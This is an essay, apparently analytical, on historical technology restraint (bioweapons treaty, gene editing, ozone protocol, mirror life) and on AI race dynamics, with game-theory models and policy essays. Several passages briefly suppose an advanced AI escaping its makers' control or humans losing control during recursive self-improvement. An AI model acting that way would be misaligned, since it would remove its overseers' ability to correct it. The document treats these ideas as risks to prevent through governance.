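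The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them used genetic engineering to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to what Berg had asked scientists not to do in his letter. When anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

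Western governments got detailed evidence from inside the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Detection had taken about sixteen years, which would be far too slow for an AI agreement if the breakout time were a few months.

Without inspectors, Soviet scientists also had no way to confirm that the Americans were keeping their word. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their disused facilities in 1991. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and that cheap biological ones would mostly help weaker countries. Fear that the other side is cheating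 drives the stag hunt, although Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons in any case.

Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. In November 2026 the convention had 189 members but still no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that efforts to strengthen it must cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as those that AI makes possible. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

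The Soviet Union, one of the two leading powers, violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention from the start, though the convention may have kept other countries from starting programmes. A limit on AI research could fail in the same way, since a small research group would be easier to hide than the institutes of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

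Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. A group of European countries signed a protocol against human cloning in January 1998, and dozens of countries passed their own bans, though the United States never passed a federal one. In 2005, governments at the UN could agree only on a non-binding declaration. Nobody has ever shown that a cloned human exists. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced one but offered no proof.

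The law probably deserves little credit for the absence of human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed eggs, and primates were harder still. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by a similar method. They had placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. Anyone trying to clone a person would have had to accept many failed pregnancies to produce a child that very few parents wanted.

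Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants would inherit, is a better test. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool introduced in 2012, made it fairly easy to attempt, and a parent might well want to use it to spare a child a disease. At a summit in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. It was already illegal in many countries.

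In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and their misgivings had not stopped him. The public learned of the twins after their birth, from a journalist who had found the trial's registration and from He himself.

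Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui's experiment, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. He had expected prestige, and his punishment showed would-be imitators that they should not expect any. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he did not get permission. By the end of 2025, nobody else had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby.

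The rules against heritable embryo editing do seem to have slowed it, although one person broke them. Without the rules, fertility clinics would probably have started offering the procedure, or at least running trials. Laboratory research on embryos continued, so the rules delayed the births of edited children more than the knowledge needed for them. Parents gave up little, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Commercial interest has still grown. In 2025 an American startup called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe, while three industry and scientific bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

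The rules survived the breach because its effects stayed small. Three gene-edited children gave China no advantage that other countries had to match, whereas a successful secret AI project might give its owner such an advantage.

### The Montreal Protocol: ending a product that people already used

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

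Accounts differ on how settled the science was. IDOS's *World Ozone Day* describes even the link between some of the chemicals and ozone loss as uncertain at the time, while Carbon Neutrality Canada lists scientific consensus among the reasons for success. The two accounts are compatible because stronger evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole came soon after the treaty was signed. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. At later meetings, governments agreed to a full phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones. The treaty provided for such revisions. As the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains, expert panels report on the science, technology and economics, and the parties then review the controls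 at least every four years.

Two provisions of the Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to join. Parties restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal representation in governing the fund. Every UN member state eventually ratified the treaty.

The trade measures change the games described earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who raced alone got 4, and mutual restraint gave each player 3. Suppose that the country showing restraint cuts off trade with the one that races, at a cost of *t* to the racer. Racing alone is now worth

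$$4 - t$$

so restraint is the better reply to restraint once *t* is above 1. If both race, neither imposes the penalty, and a country that held back alone would still get 0 instead of 2. The dilemma has become a stag hunt. For AI, the obvious goods to withhold are advanced chips and the machines that make them. The penalty would be small for a country that could make its own, however, and between two powers of similar size the one imposing it would suffer too.

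By the 2020s, countries had phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Many manufacturers first switched to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone. The Climate Leadership Council's *Lessons for Climate Action* reports the first recorded fall in atmospheric HCFC levels, of 0.75%. Other substitutes, called HFCs, spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well.

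There was cheating on this ban too. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air samples, that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The increase had not shown up in countries' own annual reports. The following year other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Detection took six years, but the delay did little harm because ozone recovers over decades.

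The Montreal Protocol was a success, but it removed a product already in use and sped up the technology that replaced it, so it was not a slowing regime in the sense used for AI. The Balsillie Papers' *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* notes that the treaty set timetables without prescribing any single alternative, which encouraged companies everywhere to look for one. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and could expect to sell the substitutes. A company whose whole business is frontier AI would find a cap on it much harder to accept, unless safer kinds of AI could earn comparable profits. The treaty's design carries over best, in particular its limits that governments can tighten as evidence comes in and its benefits that only members receive.

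### Mirror life: stopping a decade or more ahead

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Because immune systems, viruses and antibiotics mostly recognise molecules by their shape, such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

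Scientists raised the danger of mirror life as early as 1992, yet funders treated it as an attractive challenge for another quarter of a century. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group seeking to design and build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work. In December 2024, an international group of scientists published a warning in *Science* and a long technical report, which concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it.

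Since then, several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should make it unless future research convincingly rules out severe risks. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) record in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly called for international safeguards in February 2026. In their brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers urged governments to define "red lines" well before anyone could cross them.

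None of this amounts to a binding agreement. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, whose four co-chairs include the head of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is still drafting recommendations. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) was written in November 2026 to give governments a common set of facts for discussions that were only beginning. Verification hardly exists either. Current surveillance methods recognise only natural molecules, so MacKenzie and colleagues propose a test using fluorescent dyes that would emit differently polarised light when attached to mirror-image structures. Participants at a UK government meeting in January 2025 supported an international agreement to monitor the research, but noted that "bad actors" could ignore it.

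Even so, direct work on creating a mirror organism seems to have stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no research group known to be trying. Experts had estimated that it would take 10 to 30 years, so it is too early to say how long the delay will be, but this may turn out to be the clearest case of slowing among the five.

Deciding which research to ban is harder. Drugs made from mirror-image molecules may last longer in the body, and some researchers want to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, to make those drugs easier to manufacture. This would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed for *Danger in the mirror*, opposes building a mirror ribosome but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Research on ordinary synthetic cells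 also brings mirror life closer. A ban on only the final step would allow all this research to continue, which could shorten the breakout time.

### Do the successes only show that nobody wanted the technology?

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people have delayed or abandoned many promising technologies that seemed inevitable at the time. In a note on the underlying survey, Maas counts about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. Katja Grace has compiled a similar list of restrained technologies.

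Such lists can omit real cases of restraint and include false ones. When a laboratory or ministry quietly drops an idea, it leaves no product and often no documents, so historians will miss some of the best examples. But a search for technologies that don't exist will also turn up many that were too expensive, worked badly or had few buyers. Electric cars lost out to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, and poor batteries explain that at least as well as any social choice. To estimate how often restraint works, a historian would have to start with technologies that many people wanted and could nearly build at some date, and then follow all of them. The five cases above can't be used for that estimate, because each is well known for the attempt to restrain it.

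Cheating and money can help show whether anyone wanted a technology at the time. Stanford's patent application, the Soviet institutes, He Jiankui's experiment and the illegal CFC-11 are all evidence of real demand. There is much less evidence of demand for human cloning. The table shows the demand for each technology beside the outcome.

| Case | What people gave up | What happened |
|---|---|---|
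| Recombinant DNA | Months of work in a field with huge medical and commercial promise | Short pause, then regulated growth |
| Biological weapons | Little for a nuclear power, in American eyes; more in Soviet eyes | Ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| Human cloning | Very little | No confirmed birth, but weak demand and poor technique explain much of this |
| Heritable genome editing | A modest medical benefit, perhaps a larger market later | Slowing, with one known breach |
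| CFCs | Cheap chemicals, soon replaced by others | Near-complete phase-out, with some cheating |
| Mirror life | Almost nothing, on most current views | Direct work apparently stopped, with no binding agreement |

This pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI, because scientists held back the most valuable of these technologies, recombinant DNA, for the shortest time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a global halt to dangerous AI development, concedes that the comparable cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before progress has to stop. It adds that AI may need more monitoring than other technologies, because the same data centers serve harmless and dangerous purposes.

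However, the size of the forgone gain depends partly on what people believe about the danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now holds that a mirror organism "offers no practical benefit". *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis had earlier imagined a separate industrial biology that natural viruses could not infect. That resistance has since become the main reason for alarm. Mirror cells would be as useful in a factory now as in 2019, but far fewer scientists think the benefits could be worth the risk. Leaders who came to expect a superintelligence to escape its makers' control might similarly stop counting it as a gain.

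Such a change of mind would be harder for AI because the benefits arrive before the danger. Biologists could give up mirror cells while keeping mirror-image drugs, and improving those drugs doesn't create mirror bacteria. An AI company improves the product it already sells by training a more capable model, and nobody knows in advance which improvement will be the dangerous one. A limit set safely below that point would therefore deny its members useful models as well as dangerous ones for as long as it lasted.

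## 2013 to 2023: How the race became the default assumption about AI

### A race that someone always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how a race to build the first powerful AI would affect the care that developers took. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, as a technical report in October 2013, when no AI system could hold a sensible conversation. The journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

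In their model, several teams compete. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

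Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or the follower can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it the higher score and a payoff of almost *s* − *D*. It stays back as long as

$$s(1-e) \ge s - D, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \le D/e$$

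If the leader took more precautions than this, the follower would overtake it. The paper's formula for the leader's safety is therefore *D*/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also derived formulas for the overall risk when capabilities are random, given how much teams know about them. The table shows the results for teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities fall anywhere in a range twice as wide as the safety scale.

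| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make matters worse, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

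Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information could lead them to take more risks. A leading team has more reason to cut corners if it can see a rival close behind than if it has no information. This result may not apply to verification of an agreement. Inspectors would reveal how far each side had got, but teams in the model can use what they learn only to decide how many risks to take, not to enforce a deal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

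The model leaves out agreements between the teams, although both could gain from one. In the second example above, the leader's payoff is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.6. If both teams committed to complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.75. The teams would need a way to enforce the deal, because otherwise the follower could break it, win with a safety level just under 0.8, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.75. The paper mentions such agreements only in passing, as something that friendlier teams might consider.

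The model also leaves out when the AI is built. One team always builds it, and the teams' choices affect only which team does so and how safely. The model therefore can't represent a regime that slows development. This is reasonable in a model of how racing affects safety, but the result isn't evidence that nobody can slow a race.

### From Bostrom's book to OpenAI's charter

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the problem to a much wider audience. Bostrom warned that a project afraid of losing its lead would neglect safety, and that a project far enough ahead might gain lasting dominance over the world. He recommended collaboration, partly because it would reduce the need for haste.

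The book also contains Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. The conjecture does not specify when each capability arrives or in what order, so it does not imply that slowing down is futile, though it can sound that way. Bostrom thought the order mattered a great deal, and he wanted to delay dangerous technologies relative to the ones that protect against them. He also pointed out that scientists who call cutting a field's funding futile seldom say the same about increasing it.

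Others were less hopeful that anyone could affect the timing. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. Altman thought "almost definitely not", so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reproduces the message. His reasoning is close to a pure form of the race assumption, which takes AI's arrival as given and holds that people can still change who builds it first. He and Musk helped to found OpenAI that December.

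In 2017, AI researchers meeting at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975, drew up a set of principles for their own field. One, headed "Race Avoidance", was that developers should cooperate so that competition wouldn't lead them to cut corners on safety (Conn, 2017, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*), but it didn't call for slower development.

OpenAI went further in its April 2018 charter. It wrote that it feared a race in the late stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

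OpenAI's promise to help a competitor win was unusual. In the 2013 model, keeping it would reduce the number of teams and increase the leader's advantage, both of which usually make the race safer. But it would not delay AGI, and the assistance might bring it forward. OpenAI also kept the right to decide which rivals were value-aligned, and the others would still be in the race. According to the same charter, OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which committed it to racing until a value-aligned rival came close to building AGI.

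OpenAI's newer statement of its aims omits the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is closer to a slowdown than the 2018 clause was, because it would involve several developers waiting. But the statement does not specify what would start such a period, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell when one should begin.

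### How talk of a race can start one

Meanwhile, governments had begun to describe AI as a contest between countries. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the American defence think tank CNAS, opens with Putin's remark.

Technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for government money and against restrictions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting work such as facial recognition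 would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race was dangerous in itself and could help to bring one about. They distinguished the risks of this description from those of an actual race, such as neglect of safety. They asked researchers to look for other ways of presenting AI that would encourage collaboration.

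Talk of a race would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can in a stag hunt, where each side goes slow only if it is confident that the other will too. A leader who hears every week that China is racing may lose that confidence and start to race, which gives China a reason to do the same. The warning therefore matters most to people who think both countries would prefer to go slow together. It doesn't show that the race is imaginary, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies' competition for a small number of talented researchers.

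### What would make companies cooperate

A year later, three researchers at OpenAI considered what could lead companies to hold back together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that many AI companies would prefer to take more care than competition allows. They named five things that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to a number in the earlier games:

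| Factor | In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier |
|---|---|
| High trust | A higher probability *p* that the other side will go slow |
| Shared upside | A larger payoff when both go slow (3) |
| Low exposure | A smaller loss for a side that goes slow alone (0) |
| Low advantage | A smaller prize for a side that races alone (4) |
| Shared downside | A worse result when both race (2) |

A company doesn't have to change all of these at once. If the prize for racing alone fell from 4 to 2, A would go slow whenever *p* was above two thirds. If going slow alone were also worth 1 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to one half. Askell and colleagues suggested ways to change these numbers, including joint research, more outside oversight of development and correcting mistaken beliefs about AI. Correcting those beliefs could matter a great deal if companies overestimate the prize.

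The three researchers doubted some common beliefs about that prize. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and enter a market where the regulations are clearer. AI development may also have no finish line, and companies could go on trying to stay ahead of one another, as in many other industries. The researchers presented their analysis as a study of pessimistic cases in which whoever is first gains at least a moderate advantage, and said such an advantage might not exist.

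Most of their proposals would regulate a race without slowing it. But they did want companies to be willing to delay a release or abandon unsafe research. A rule that made every company abandon unsafe research could delay a capability for all of them.

### Katja Grace's case for thinking about a slowdown

By 2022, many people who feared that AI might kill everyone were still reluctant to discuss slowing it down. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022) that her colleagues had been willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet considered it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She tentatively thought some slowing would be worthwhile, and was more confident that people had dismissed the idea without applying the same ambition to it.

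The main objection was that if careful people slow down, reckless ones will win. Grace replied with a series of simple games. Building powerful AI costs a side one unit. If only one side builds, it takes ten units from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. But there is also a chance *d* that building AI destroys everything, in which case both sides lose ten. Against a rival who holds back, building is therefore worth

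$$10(1-d) - 10d - 1 = 9 - 20d$$

and holding back is worth 0, so building pays only if *d* is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, holding back costs ten units in any case, while building costs 1 + 10*d*, so building pays up to a risk of 90%. Grace worked through the case where *d* is 50%; the thresholds follow from the same payoffs.

| Chance that AI destroys everything | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
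|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

The first row describes an arms race, which has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The second describes a stag hunt. The third describes what Grace called a suicide race, in which neither side has a reason to build AI, whatever the other does. The same competitors could be playing any of these games, depending on how dangerous AI is.

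Grace's invented payoffs favor racing, because they make extinction no worse for a player than losing to a rival. If extinction meant a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%. People who accept that range could disagree about which game they are in merely because they disagree about how bad losing to China would be.

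Even a side that knows its rival is racing may do better by not racing. In another of Grace's examples, unaligned AI (AI whose goals don't match its makers' goals) has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. The first side's safety research is half as useful to the rival as to itself. Under those assumptions, the first side should put everything into safety and accept that it will lose, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe AI. The result depends heavily on the rival using the research, and Grace doesn't claim her numbers are realistic.

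Grace also answered practical objections, including that coordinating the whole world was hopeless. She replied that people everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to. If building superintelligence is equally bad for the builder, then spreading good information could achieve much of this coordination. But this would fail with anyone who doubts the danger, and a company that earns money from each better model has a strong reason to doubt it.

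Others said that the United States couldn't slow down because China would continue. Grace pointed out that China would then be in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. People tended to ask what "we" could do, meaning Americans or the AI safety community, and to give up when that group had no good move, even though someone else might have one.

She answered the complaint that regulators wouldn't understand AI by saying that ignorant regulation slows things all the time. That is probably true within one country. But clumsy rules could also slow safety research, or push development towards companies and countries they don't cover, so an international slowdown would need more skill than she suggested.

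Grace conceded less to the objection that a delay of only a year or two is pointless. In a year, safety researchers can do more work, governments can change, and public opinion can shift, as it did within weeks when Covid-19 spread in early 2020. She was unsure whether it would be better to save the delay for later. If a leading developer can delay for only a limited time, it may be best to do so when AI is more capable and researchers can study the systems they fear.

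Her essay separated how developers behave from what is good for them. Grace later illustrated this distinction in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), which imagines several cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. The cities are racing, but if the horses are full of soldiers, a city gains nothing by finishing first.

### Most technologies aren't races

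Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from history in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Electricity, cars and computers made inventors and investors rich, and some cities became centres of an industry, but no country gained lasting power over the others, and every developed country has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander expected AI to be more like stealth bombers, where a country that is behind has somewhat worse ones.

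AI would be a race in the full sense only if recursive self-improvement made a lead of a few months overwhelming. Alexander thinks that nobody would then have time to test one version before a far more powerful one replaced it, and that humans would probably lose control. This makes it hard to use the race as an excuse for neglecting safety. Only people who expect sudden superintelligence, rather than an ordinary technology, have an urgent race to win, and they also have the most reason to worry about whether it will obey anyone.

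By late 2026, AI seemed to be somewhere between those two possibilities. Alexander wrote that a gap of two years would leave a country with "slightly worse AIs", but METR's time horizons now grow a hundredfold in two years. A rival that far behind would have a lot to worry about, even if superintelligence didn't appear overnight. It could still steal or copy the technology, as Alexander suggests, but the leader might have used its advantage first.

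Alexander also doubts it would matter much who won. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners would create so much wealth that any leader who wasn't a sadist could let everyone live well, and he would trust Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg to do that. In the 2013 model, this means enmity (*e*) should be close to zero. With *e* at 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. People who fear permanent dictatorship would set *e* much higher, and evidence about electricity or cars would not change their minds.

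### The six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public AI model, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated eight days later, asked all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose it if developers couldn't arrange it quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. Other AI research could continue.

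OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a month before the letter, said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used to train new models. The letter quoted this passage and added, "That point is now." A leading developer had therefore already accepted the principle of an agreed slowdown, and the disagreement was about when it should start.

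The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. The Decoder found three researchers from Google's AI company DeepMind among them. The number of signatures reached 27,565 by early May and eventually passed 31,000.

Many signatories didn't expect a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, wrote to 143 of the earliest, heard back from 37, and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had much hope that developers would stop. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter but wanted technology leaders to say publicly that AI was too important to leave to the market. Others hoped to alert regulators, or to give companies an excuse to be cautious. The sample is small, and people embarrassed by the letter's failure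 may have been especially keen to say they had never expected it to succeed. Still, not every signatory was endorsing the particular pause the letter proposed.

No major developer announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Governments set rules for AI development but let the race continue. In October, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the US government, but the order did not restrict how fast they could train new models.

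Some critics thought six months was far too short, and others thought the time would have been wasted even if everyone had stopped. Grace had already set out the case for saving a delay until AI was more dangerous, and OpenAI wrote in its February statement that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. In September 2023 the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose argued similarly that researchers learn how to control AI by experimenting on capable systems and would make poor progress without new ones. Amodei returned to the timing of the 2023 proposal in 2026, when he was asking for a slowdown himself.

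The pause might also have produced little lasting delay. The letter covered training runs but not chip manufacturing or research into more efficient methods. If the largest training run normally doubled in size every six months, a company that skipped one could still have bought the chips for the next and started in September at the size it would have reached anyway. Some delay would have remained because developers also learn from each model they train, but perhaps not much.

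These criticisms are better arguments against the letter's design than against pausing in 2023. Researchers understood GPT-4 poorly and had plenty to study in it. The biologists' pause of 1974 lasted only about a month longer than the one the letter proposed, but the biologists had only a short list of experiments to assess. Developers and experts in 2023 would have had the much larger task of writing rules to make AI safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the letter didn't specify what evidence would meet that standard or who would judge it.

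The letter also didn't specify how anyone would verify the pause or what would happen to a company that secretly kept training. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who had signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that AI companies didn't want to destroy the world but probably wouldn't pause, partly because they didn't trust one another to do the same.

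## 2024 to January 2026: Hopeful futures that depend on staying ahead

Kuipers had seen distrust among AI companies, and from 2024 several widely read accounts of a good future with AI assumed a similar distrust between countries. They predicted that China would keep developing AI whatever the United States did, and most concluded that the United States or its allies had to stay ahead.

### Win first, share afterwards

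In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares the military value of superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would do decades of weapons research in that time.

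He also wants the lead for safety. At some point during recursive self-improvement, developers may need to stop for perhaps six months to make sure they can control what they are building. A country two years ahead could pause that long, but a country two months ahead would be too afraid of its rival. An international safety treaty "seems fanciful" to Aschenbrenner, since any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

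The Soviet Union had refused a similar order of steps in the Baruch Plan. Aschenbrenner's version can work only if China is unable to catch up, but he also argues that China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He acknowledges that if China expected to lose, it might try to sabotage Western projects before negotiating.

Amodei reached a similar strategy in an essay that is mostly about benefits. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies. In that time, biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress, and doctors could cure most mental illness or treat it much better. In a "dream scenario", poor countries' economies would grow by 20% a year. Over a decade, that would raise income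 per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to about $12,400, close to China's level when he wrote. He also hopes AI could make courts more impartial, but he is less confident about its effect on wealth inequality.

Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace by itself. He therefore proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly, secure its own supply of chips and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to every country that supported its aims. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, also uses the word "entente", and that other people privately call the strategy "crush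 China".

In Amodei's essay, only the hopes for peace and governance depend on anyone being ahead in AI. A cure for cancer would work just as well if the AI that found it arrived a few years later, for everyone at once. Most of what he hopes for is compatible with a slower, agreed timetable. He doesn't consider one because he thinks market forces drive the basic development of AI, which he says "seems inevitable".

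In his next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026), Amodei was much more worried. AI was by then doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei thought AI might be only a year or two from building its successors autonomously. He wanted limited rules at first, and stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appeared. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that export controls would hold autocracies back for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to develop AI more carefully and still win. By June 2026, he was calling measures such as transparency laws and export controls "not enough".

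### A slowdown by one side

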